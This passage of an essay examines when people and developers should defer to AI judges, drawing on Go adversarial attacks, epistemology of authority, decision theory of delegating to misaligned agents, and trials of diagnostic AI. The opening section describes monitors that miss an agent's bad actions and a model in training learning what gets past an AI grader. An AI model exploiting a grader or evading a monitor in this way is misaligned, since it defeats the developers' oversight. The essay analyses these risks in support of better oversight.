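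The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. If a monitor misses 1% of bad actions and the developer shuts an agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the agent has only a 1% chance of getting its first bad action through and little chance of getting a second through. But in training, a rejected answer does the model almost no harm, and the model learns something about the judge. A developer who can't make the judge perfect can therefore gain protection by limiting attempts, recording rejections and changing the judge while the search continues. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar defense for Go, in which the defender keeps updating while attackers look for weaknesses. Adding a second judge helps less if both make the same mistakes, as several Go programs did with loops.

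### People have blind spots too

People also make mistakes that an opponent can exploit, and nobody expects a human judge to be perfect. One participant in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined an exact simulation of Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could play millions of times. A program trained on those games might well learn to beat it. If so, KataGo may have lost less because it is a machine than because an attacker with that many attempts can beat any player.

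The Go experiments can't rule out similar weaknesses in humans. Amateurs resist the loop attacks almost every time, but the researchers trained the attackers only against programs. The image experiments with the simulated retina have the same limit, because the researchers searched only for changes that fooled the networks. A fair comparison would need a separate search for human weaknesses, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

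Tseng and colleagues offer a standard that avoids part of this problem. They call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and consistently do much better. KataGo does not meet this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could easily save the game. A simulated Carlsen might lose to his specially trained opponent and still meet it, if ordinary players would also lose from the positions in which he was beaten.

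For someone choosing a judge, how each candidate performs under the pressure it would actually face matters more than how they compare under equal pressure. An attacker can practise in private on a copy of a program, and whatever works on the copy should work on every identical one. Nobody can reset a human reviewer's memory and try again a million times, and a reviewer who has fallen for a trick may recognise it the next time. Suppose that a person checks ten bad answers a week, that an AI grader checks ten million while another model is being trained, and that each wrongly approves 1%. The person approves about one bad answer every ten weeks, while the grader approves 100,000, and the model being trained can learn from all of them. The developer may still have to use the AI grader, because no team of people could check ten million answers, but the 99% of bad answers it catches may fall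 as the model learns what gets past it.

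## When is it rational to defer to a better judge?

When a developer lets an AI grader settle questions its staff could have decided, the developer is deferring to the grader, much as patients defer to doctors. The simplest argument for deferring relies on track records.

Suppose a bank clerk can tell forged signatures from real ones 70% of the time, a program can do so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34% of signatures, and the program will be right in 79% of those disagreements. If the clerk always accepts the program's verdict, the bank gets 90% right. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, the bank gets only 80% right. To improve on the program, she would have to be right more than half the times she overrules it.

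The argument is sound if she knows only her own and the program's overall records. If she can also tell how sure she and the program should each be about a particular signature, she may do better than the program. For example, the program might be almost guessing about a customer whose handwriting she knows well. In the face recognition study described earlier, combining the machine's judgments with those of a less accurate person often gave better results than the machine alone.

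### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strict view of deference, called preemptionism, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to Jäger's summary in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their own earlier reasons for and against it. Zagzebski adapted this view from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that she wanted to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, to people who value autonomy. She was not writing about AI, but her definition of an authority leaves room for it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority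 if a conscientious person would let it stand in for them in seeking the truth.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers applying preemptionism to AI systems. Some of them outperform specialists, don't get tired and improve faster than any person could, so the track-record argument seems unusually strong for them. But Lange thinks three old objections to preemptionism are also stronger when applied to AI.

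An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. A program that compares signatures, for example, may have no data showing that the clerk watched the customer sign. Lange worries that users will be so impressed by a system's record that they assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

Preemptionism can also trap people in a corrupt community, because they keep deferring to the authorities the community taught them to trust. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what their users read. Many current models write out their reasoning and state how confident they are, so Lange goes too far in adding that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user to a mistake. But a model's stated reasoning and confidence can mislead, as KataGo's confidence did when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in games it was about to lose.

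Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict may end up with the right diagnosis without knowing why it is right. This matters little to a patient who only wants the correct treatment, but the doctor may need to explain the diagnosis or notice when the treatment isn't working.

Only the first objection is to the claim that replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgment is the best way to get the right answer. A preemptionist can reply to the second that corrupt authorities aren't reliable and so don't qualify for deference, though this doesn't help people who can't tell which authorities are corrupt. The third is about understanding, which a person may want in addition to the truth.

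Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the system's output adds to the user's reasons. The user should still defer by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of these four cases:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which testers have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
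4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In most cases this leads to the same belief as preemptionism. Preemptionists could also accept the first two conditions, since a system that is biased or outside its domain is not an authority on the question. The disagreement is about the fourth condition. It gives the right result for the clerk who watched the customer sign, but a clerk with a vague hunch could also persuade herself that the program had missed something. The bank could tell these clerks apart by recording how often each is right when she overrules the program. Without such a record, the bank would have to trust a clerk's sense of when to overrule, and people often misjudge what a model can do.

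Lange argues that his view helps human experts keep their skills, because they have to watch for these four conditions for withholding deference, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics or politics. The claim about skills is doubtful, because an expert who defers by default may rarely work through a case herself. She would probably keep her skills only if she reached her own answer before seeing the system's. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

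### Does an authority have to understand?

Lange's view assumes that an AI system can be an authority. He draws on the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who argues that some can. If being an authority means being better placed to provide reliable knowledge, it doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate. AI systems already advise people who can't understand how they work, just as lawyers advise clients who don't know the law.

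Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be genuine experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But a person who has learned to use an AI system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the AI system alone can have only weak authority in certain contexts.

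Another dispute is whether laypeople may trust an opaque AI system in the same way that they trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the comparison, denying that partial opacity makes both doctors and AI systems "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also criticises people who present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which it could be without being an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

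Part of this dispute is about words. We don't think thermometers understand heat, but we rely on them because people have checked them against other thermometers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, similarly argues that revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI does little to answer the important questions.

But understanding is one reason to expect an expert's success to extend to unfamiliar cases. A doctor who understands a disease might recognise a patient who doesn't fit the usual pattern, while a system that relies on the pattern may apply it anyway. KataGo's record in ordinary games contained no sign that it would misjudge loops.

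### Experts who doubt themselves

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes an exact test of when a source deserves deference, which neither preemptionism nor the total evidence view gives. By this test, you defer to an expert if you would rather let their probabilities settle your decisions than use your own.

An older rule, called Reflection, is to copy the expert. If you learn that a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, you should give it 70% too. In symbols,

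π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

where π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they are, and ρ for one set of probabilities that the expert might have. The rule covers every claim q.

Reflection fails when experts aren't sure that their own opinions deserve deference, as sensible people often aren't. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest. In one of their examples there are only two possibilities, a and b, and the expert's opinion depends on which is true:

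| | Your confidence in a | The expert's confidence in a |
|---|---|---|
| If a is true | 50% | 90% |
| If b is true | 50% | 20% |

Suppose you learn that the expert is 90% confident of a. Under Reflection, you should be 90% confident too. But the expert holds that opinion only if a is true, so you should be certain of a. The expert isn't certain, because they leave a 10% chance that b is true and that the opinion worth deferring to is 20% instead. The same problem arises with every modest expert. Once you suppose that a particular opinion is the expert one, you are certain that it is, but the person who holds it is not, so you can't match all of their probabilities.

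The most popular repair is to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning that theirs was the expert opinion, but this rule is too weak. An expert might be 80% confident of b when a is true and 80% confident of a when b is true. After learning which opinion was the expert one, they would know the truth, so the rule allows you to defer to them. Yet without that information, they would lose every even-odds bet on a or b.

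The power-of-attorney test gives the right answer for both experts. Suppose you must bet on a or b, gaining 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Because you give each a 50% chance, you expect to gain nothing from either bet. If a is true, the expert in the table bets on a, expecting to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If b is true, the expert bets on b, expecting to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. You therefore gain 1 either way by letting this expert choose, but lose 1 if you let the expert who is always on the wrong side choose.

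Dorst and colleagues proved that you should be willing to hand over every decision exactly when you have what they call Total Trust:

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, t is any threshold, E_P(X) is the expert's estimate and E_π is yours. Total Trust requires that if you learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t. In the example, learning that the expert was at least 90% confident of a would make you 100% confident. Total Trust allows this because it lets you go further than the expert in the same direction.

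### Better on every measure of accuracy

Handing over every decision is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate, in a demanding sense. A scoring rule measures how far an estimate is from the truth. It is proper if people always expect their best score from reporting what they really think. One proper rule is the Brier score,

(probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. In the two-possibility example, your score is 0.25 whichever is true. The expert's is 0.01 if a is true and 0.04 if b is. Dorst and colleagues proved that you should be willing to outsource every decision exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper scoring rule.

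Half of the proof is simple. Choosing which estimate to report is a decision whose payoff is the score. If you would let the expert make every decision for you, you would let them make this one, and they would report their own estimate. So you must expect their estimate to score at least as well as yours.

The other half relies on the word "every". Many decisions depend on whether a probability is above some threshold. You might carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30% but move a wedding indoors only if it is above 80%. Some proper rules give nearly all their weight to errors around the 30% threshold, and others to errors around the 80% threshold. If you expect the expert to do at least as well on all of them, you expect the same at every threshold.

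The scoring rules also have to cover estimates of quantities, not just probabilities of yes/no claims. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, and you give these outcomes chances of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26 by accepting. The expert has one of three sets of probabilities, and each gives the gamble an expected gain of at least 0.3, so the expert will accept. It is therefore rational for you to decide for yourself, even though you expect the expert to be more accurate than you about every yes/no claim on all the standard proper scoring rules.

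All of this assumes that the expert chooses using its own probabilities and your preferences. It also compares letting the expert decide with ignoring the expert. If you can see the expert's opinion first and know how to interpret it, deciding for yourself is at least as good as delegating, as Lange's total evidence view would suggest. Delegation is attractive when there are too many decisions to make yourself, or when people are bad at interpreting the expert's opinions.

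Few experts deserve deference on every question. You may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether your food has spoiled. A forecaster can deserve deference on a single question even if her calibration is imperfect. Suppose she is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of dry weather on another quarter, and is always right. On the remaining days she gives rain a 60% chance, but it rains on only half of them. You can't tell which kind of day it is, so you always give rain a 50% chance. Each day, someone offers you a bet that is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 55%. You would always refuse. The forecaster would accept on three-quarters of days, and it would rain on two-thirds of those. You do better by letting her choose, even though her 60% forecasts are too high.

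### What one accuracy figure leaves out

A benchmark usually reports only the share of questions that a system gets right. This is much weaker evidence than the theorem requires, and a system with a large lead on a benchmark can still make bad decisions. An invented medical case, based on another set of probabilities from Dorst and colleagues, shows this.

Of every 100 patients, 40 have disease A, 10 have B and 50 have C. A doctor can't tell the diseases apart, so she gives every patient a 40% chance of A, 10% of B and 50% of C. A model gives patients with C the same chances as the doctor does, but it gives patients with A or B a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. The doctor's best guess is always C, so she is right 50% of the time. The model's best guess is right 90% of the time. Its expected Brier score is also better than the doctor's for predicting A and C, and equal to hers for B.

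Now suppose that a drug adds 15 units of health for a patient with A and takes away 85 from anyone else. It is worth giving only if the chance of A is above 85%. The doctor gives it to nobody. The model gives it to all 50 patients with A or B, which changes their total health by 40 × 15 − 10 × 85 = −250 units. The model is overconfident because it puts these patients' chance of A above 85% when only 80% of them have it. With a safer drug that was worth giving whenever the chance of A was above 60%, the model would do much better than the doctor.

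Accuracy can also mislead because a model and a person make mistakes that differ in cost. Expected cost is

cost per decision = error rate × average cost of an error

Suppose an AI system that approves invoices makes errors 5% of the time, at an average cost of 3 units, while a clerk makes errors 10% of the time, at an average cost of 1 unit. Over 100 invoices, the system's errors cost 15 units and the clerk's cost 10, so the clerk is the better choice unless the system saves more than 0.05 units per invoice in wages and time. Because the system makes half as many errors, its total error cost is lower only if its average error costs less than twice as much as the clerk's.

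Developers could make benchmark results more useful for such decisions by reporting how often a model is right at each level of confidence and which kinds of error it makes. A hospital that needs the model for only one decision about one drug could use a simpler test. It could apply the model's advice to a sample of past patients whose diseases it knows, add up the gains and losses, and compare the total with what its doctors achieved. The result would not justify trusting the model with other decisions.

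### When the judge has other aims

An expert who is better informed than you may still want something different. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. A principal decides whether to delegate to an agent, such as an AI system, without knowing exactly what it believes or wants. Her choice depends on the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the decisions and options available to it.

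If an agent shares a person's values and faces the same decisions, she should let it make all of them only if she has Total Trust in it. If its values may differ, the condition for delegating every decision is nearly as strict as perfect alignment. Once she learned what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of actions. The proof covers a rich set of possible decisions, so if they ranked even one pair differently, she could face that choice and regret delegating it.

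Delegating a kind of work is much easier to justify than endorsing every decision it involves. Suppose a purchasing agent knows suppliers better than you do but slightly favours one of them. You would not endorse every purchase he makes, because he will choose his favourite even when a rival is slightly better. But if his knowledge saves you 2 units per purchase on average and his bias costs you 0.5, hiring him is still worthwhile.

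Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open the box and receive the amount, or leave it shut and receive nothing. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob, the agent, learns one amount that is not in the box before he decides. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But his own payoff from an open box is either 4 more or 3 less than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would want shut or leaves shut a box she would want open. His choices therefore earn her 1.92, less than she earns on her own, because his information adds 0.33 to her average but the mismatch in values reduces it by 0.42.

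A second example is less convincing. The box now holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice would leave it shut on her own. Bob can again rule out one amount, has a different attitude to risk and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues calculate scores that favour delegation. But even if Bob used his information exactly as Alice would, it would be worth only about $29 per box to her, so she should keep the box shut rather than pay him $50.

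Reach can change whether Alice should delegate to Bob, even when they have the same beliefs and values. In a third example, Alice can get only three kinds of box, which earn her 0.67 on average when she chooses sensibly. Bob makes the same choices but can also get two better kinds, and he averages 1.9. Alice should delegate even if he keeps 1 unit of each payoff for himself. She could even gain by delegating to someone who wanted to harm her, if the worst option available to him was better for her than the best available to her. Greater reach can also do damage, because some of the extra options may be much worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system might bring about sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would not.

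Their model assumes that both sides have consistent probabilities and preferences and choose whatever maximises expected value. They acknowledge that this rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, but argue that their result about handing over everything is still informative. If even an agent with orderly, transparent reasoning must be near-perfectly aligned, an opaque one will hardly be easier to trust. This is a reasonable warning, but it is less useful to someone who has to quantify a real system's values.

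Most benchmarks measure only one of the three factors, accuracy. A model's score on physics problems gives little information about whether it would favour its developer's products or approve the work of a similar model too readily. Reach is harder still to measure in advance. A company can compare an AI system's record with its staff's on negotiations that both could have conducted. It has no track record for negotiations that only the system could enter, or for research that no person could have done, so it would have to estimate those results in advance. This is a difficulty for proposals to defer to AI on safety research.

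## What happened when systems outscored doctors?

Medicine is a good place to test whether a high score justifies delegating work to an AI system. AI systems have outscored doctors on several tests of diagnosis, and researchers have also run trials in which patients, doctors and screening programmes used such systems for real or realistic work.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The best-known result comes from the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Nori, Daswani and colleagues presented in a 2025 Microsoft preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks difficult and instructive cases, and turned each into an interactive exercise. The player reads two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

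A language model with the full case file answers the player's questions, revealing only what the player asked for. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A second model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or above, which means treatment would be much the same as for the true diagnosis.

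MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, treated the patient's antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

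The preprint's main results were:

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the panel mainly reduced spending. The most accurate version of the system was not the cheapest. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) told the public that the system was right up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as experienced physicians, and was also more cost-effective. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did, and was cheaper only per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 against the doctors' $14,900.

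The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and added a second set of cases. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of 325 cases from emergency department records. Generalist doctors averaged 36.1% on the journal cases and 46.8% on the emergency department cases.

### Was the comparison fair?

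The doctors in the preprint had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the journal cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. The restriction was reasonable, but it took away tools that doctors use every day, while the model could still draw on whatever it had learned from medical texts in training.

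The *Science* paper removed part of this handicap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. If the two groups were otherwise alike, removing this obstacle, as Firestone recommends, cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47.

Effort may also explain part of the gap. In the preprint, doctors averaged 36 cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, about seven hours in all, and never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to finish as many cases as possible. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some may have stopped too early, which they might not have done with a real patient. They also worked entirely through typed messages, which suit a language model better than a doctor who is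 used to looking at patients.

Two other suspected problems matter little. The grader was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO ran on, so it might have favoured its own answers. But when Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 diagnoses from each side, they disagreed with only five of the 112 grades, and they thought four of those were too low. The model could also have seen the journal cases in training, but it did about as well on the 56 newest, most of which were published after its training data ended. The doctors attempted only those 56 cases, so the AI's lead can't be due to an easier set of cases.

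The choice of doctors for comparison is a bigger problem. No doctor is expected to master every field of medicine, and a generalist would usually refer these patients to a specialist. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the comparison as small and artificial. Nori and colleagues concede much of this and ask whether the right comparison would be a whole hospital team. In a sense the cases already include that comparison, since the doctors who treated these patients eventually reached the published diagnosis in all 304, though often with more time and more specialists than anyone had in the experiment.

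MAI-DxO can therefore work through difficult written cases, and does so far better than a generalist working alone. Its result is superhuman only in comparison with those generalists, but that may be the relevant comparison for a rural clinic where the alternative is a lone generalist.

### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

None of the patients in the preprint's cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues say they therefore couldn't measure false positives, which are diagnoses of diseases that patients don't have.

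Two systems can get the same score on a benchmark that contains only people with a disease, yet differ greatly in how often their positive diagnoses are right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and 100 of them have a serious disease. A system that recognises the disease in 83% of those who have it finds 83 of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses 5% of the others, or 495 people, only 14% of its positive diagnoses are right. If it wrongly diagnoses 0.5% of the others, 63% of its positive diagnoses are right.

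The emergency records in the *Science* paper are closer to ordinary practice, and the AI's lead on them was about 34 points, down from 47. But KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the records as coming from a database of emergency admissions. If that means all the patients were kept in hospital, the records still leave out everyone a doctor examined and rightly sent home.

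Another *Science* paper, from April 2026, tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 76 randomly chosen charts from a single emergency department, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Hoodline, *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds*, 2026). Using only the information available at triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time. Two physicians did so 55% and 50% of the time. The graders didn't know which answers came from the model.

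Because the patients were chosen at random, they represent a doctor's ordinary work better than a collection of famous puzzles does. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) quotes a senior author, Adam Rodman, as saying that the team did not preprocess the data at all, so the model had to work with the records as they were. But a 12-point lead on 76 patients amounts to about nine people, and two physicians are a small human baseline. The lead also shrank as more information was added to the charts. The model may be most useful in the first minutes, when little is known, and add less once the test results are in. Its makers have released much stronger models since, so 67% is a poor guide to what AI can do with these charts now.

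The researchers did not conclude that AI was ready to practise alone. They pointed out that a model can rank the right diagnosis first and still make unnecessary suggestions, which a diagnostic score doesn't measure.

### The case for AI without the doctor

In September 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture investor, went further, arguing in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will outperform both doctors alone and doctors who work with AI. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI, so he stands to gain if hospitals accept the argument. The chief executive of the American Medical Association replied that some of the studies they cite are simulations. The association represents doctors, who also have an interest in the answer, but having an interest doesn't make either side wrong.

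The reply is correct about MAI-DxO, where no patient was present and one computer program answered another's questions. It is weaker against the Boston study, which used real charts, although nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. A simulation can be good evidence of competence, but it can't establish that a system will remain competent with real patients, and Emanuel and Khosla's argument depends on that inference.

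Their claim about doctors who work with AI is the more surprising one, because a doctor who can see the AI's answer could copy it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) provides some evidence for it. In the study, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

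But in a study of lung disease, physicians who used an AI system outscored the system alone. The study compared *LungDiag*, which diagnoses respiratory illnesses from electronic health records, with nine respiratory physicians on 110 records. The system reached an F1 score, the measure used for CheXNet, of 0.745, and the best physician reached 0.541. When the physicians could use the system, they reached 0.834.

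The nine specialists may have beaten the system by recognising the right diagnosis on its short list. The system's F1 rose to 0.927 when a diagnosis anywhere in its top three counted, so the right answer was usually on the list even when it wasn't at the top. The specialists were reading records in their own field, which perhaps made this easier for them than for the doctors in Goh's experiment, who had a chatbot and a mixture of cases. Whatever the explanation, Emanuel and Khosla's claim can't be a general rule about doctors and machines, at least for the systems researchers have tested so far.

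### What 106 experiments can say about removing people

The broadest evidence on this point comes from outside medicine as well as within it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever of the two did better by itself, using a standard measure called Hedges' g:

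g ≈ (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / typical spread of the scores

On average, combinations of people and AI scored lower than the better of the two alone, with a difference of −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a random result from the combinations would beat a random result from the better of the two about 44% of the time. Combinations did outscore people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

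The −0.23 average compares combinations with whichever did better alone, which was sometimes the human, so it doesn't show that the human should be removed. Where AI was better alone, combinations did much worse than the AI (−0.54). Where people were better alone, combinations did better than the people (0.46). An employer who removed the people from those jobs would have given up the benefit of the combination and kept the weaker of the two. A hospital can't tell from the average which situation it is in.

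The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations. Suppose that a doctor and a program are both right 80% of the time, and that luck moves each measured score by about 4 points. The higher of the two scores will average just over 82%, because picking the higher score means picking the luckier one. A combination that was truly right 81% of the time would then, on average, score below it, despite being better than either alone. This effect is small in large experiments and doesn't explain a gap as large as −0.54.

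In most of the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The finding is therefore mainly about people who decide when to overrule a machine, and results varied widely even among those experiments. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before the current models. Stronger AI should increase the number of jobs where AI is better alone, which favours Emanuel and Khosla's argument, but it could also change how well people use the advice.

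The meta-analysis also can't show what happens when AI replaces the doctor in a clinic. The person in a typical experiment receives a prepared case and makes a choice, so removing them takes away only a final decision. A doctor also decides which questions to ask, feels the patient's abdomen, notices that the patient is frightened of the answer, and writes the notes that the AI reads. Without the doctor, the AI would lose the source of much of its information.

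### When patients consult the machine themselves

A randomised study published in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, comes closer to that question. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier, and his colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios about someone falling ill and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home.

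The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, again no better than people without them.

The models clearly had the medical knowledge, but people left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. They also failed to pick the right suggestion out of those they received. Two people described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

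Bean's team also tried replacing the people with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor predictor of the real people's results. This matters for MAI-DxO, whose scores came from questioning a simulated source that understood every question and answered in clinical language. A frightened person with a headache may misunderstand questions and answer in everyday language.

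The study also has limits. Its participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. The chatbots were already old when the results came out, and they mostly relied on what users volunteered, whereas MAI-DxO's main skill is choosing what to ask. A system that interviews patients well might close much of the gap. Scores on prepared cases can't show whether it would, because the three chatbots would have scored very well on them too.

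### When professionals use it

Doctors can supply the clinical description that patients leave out, but their results have been uneven too. A 2026 trial of certified diagnostic software found that it saved time without making diagnoses more accurate. A product can meet a regulator's requirements for certification without improving diagnoses. The time saved would still help a department with a long queue, but the trial doesn't support buying the software to reduce mistakes.

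Primary care clinics in Nairobi had more success. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool that the clinic company Penda Health built with OpenAI, whose staff were among the paper's authors. The tool ran in the background during a visit and alerted the clinician only when it detected a possible error. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent physicians. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. It also didn't test an AI working alone, so it can't show whether the tool would have done better without the clinicians.

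The largest success is in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to a new one in which a program first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The new routine found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The follow-up, published in January 2026, counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening may have missed. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the new routine was no worse.

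When the program in MASAI rated an image low-risk, nobody independently decided whether it needed a second reader. The trial delegated that decision to the program, but the decision was narrow and a person still had a chance to catch mistakes. The trial also measured the effect of those mistakes on the women screened.

Some researchers want to organise more of medicine this way. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports an editorial by Eric Topol, a physician-scientist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet study. Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Topol argue that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, because AI has so far been disappointing as an assistant.

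*Beyond autonomy*, by contrast, argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. It cites Microsoft's software for preparing meetings of cancer specialists, which cut hours of preparation to minutes but could not replace the discussion. It also cites a warning that AI assistance can make highly skilled people perform worse. That warning is odd support for teamwork, because if assistance harms skilled doctors, a hospital has a reason to have doctors and AI work separately. How much to separate them depends on which does each part of the job better.

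### Which judgments could doctors hand over?

The evidence is good enough to delegate a few narrow decisions, such as screening for diabetic eye disease within the limits US regulators set for IDx-DR, and deciding which mammograms need a second reader, at least in programmes like Sweden's. In both cases, the system had been tested on the kind of patient it would see, and either the system or the routine around it sent doubtful cases to a person.

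The scores support asking the AI for suggestions on difficult diagnoses. A hospital with a patient nobody can diagnose would be foolish to ignore a system that solves four in five such cases on paper. Doctors need little trust in a suggestion when a test can check it. In the hand sanitiser case, an inexpensive blood test for toxic alcohols would have exposed a wrong guess.

A judgment that nothing is wrong isn't checked by a follow-up test. If a system wrongly decides that a patient with chest pain can go home, nobody orders the test that would reveal the mistake, and the first sign may be a heart attack. The published MAI-DxO results provide the least evidence about this decision, because the preprint's cases included no one who could safely have gone home. The evidence doesn't yet support letting an AI system discharge patients, rule out serious disease or choose treatment without a clinician.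 That could change quickly, because mainly trials are missing, and it isn't clear that the systems lack the ability.

### What a decisive trial would compare

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The company gave no start date. KSL reports that testing will begin with triage in emergency waiting rooms. Testing on real patients would answer the doubt about simulated ones. But if doctors still make all the decisions, it won't show what happens to patients when the system decides.

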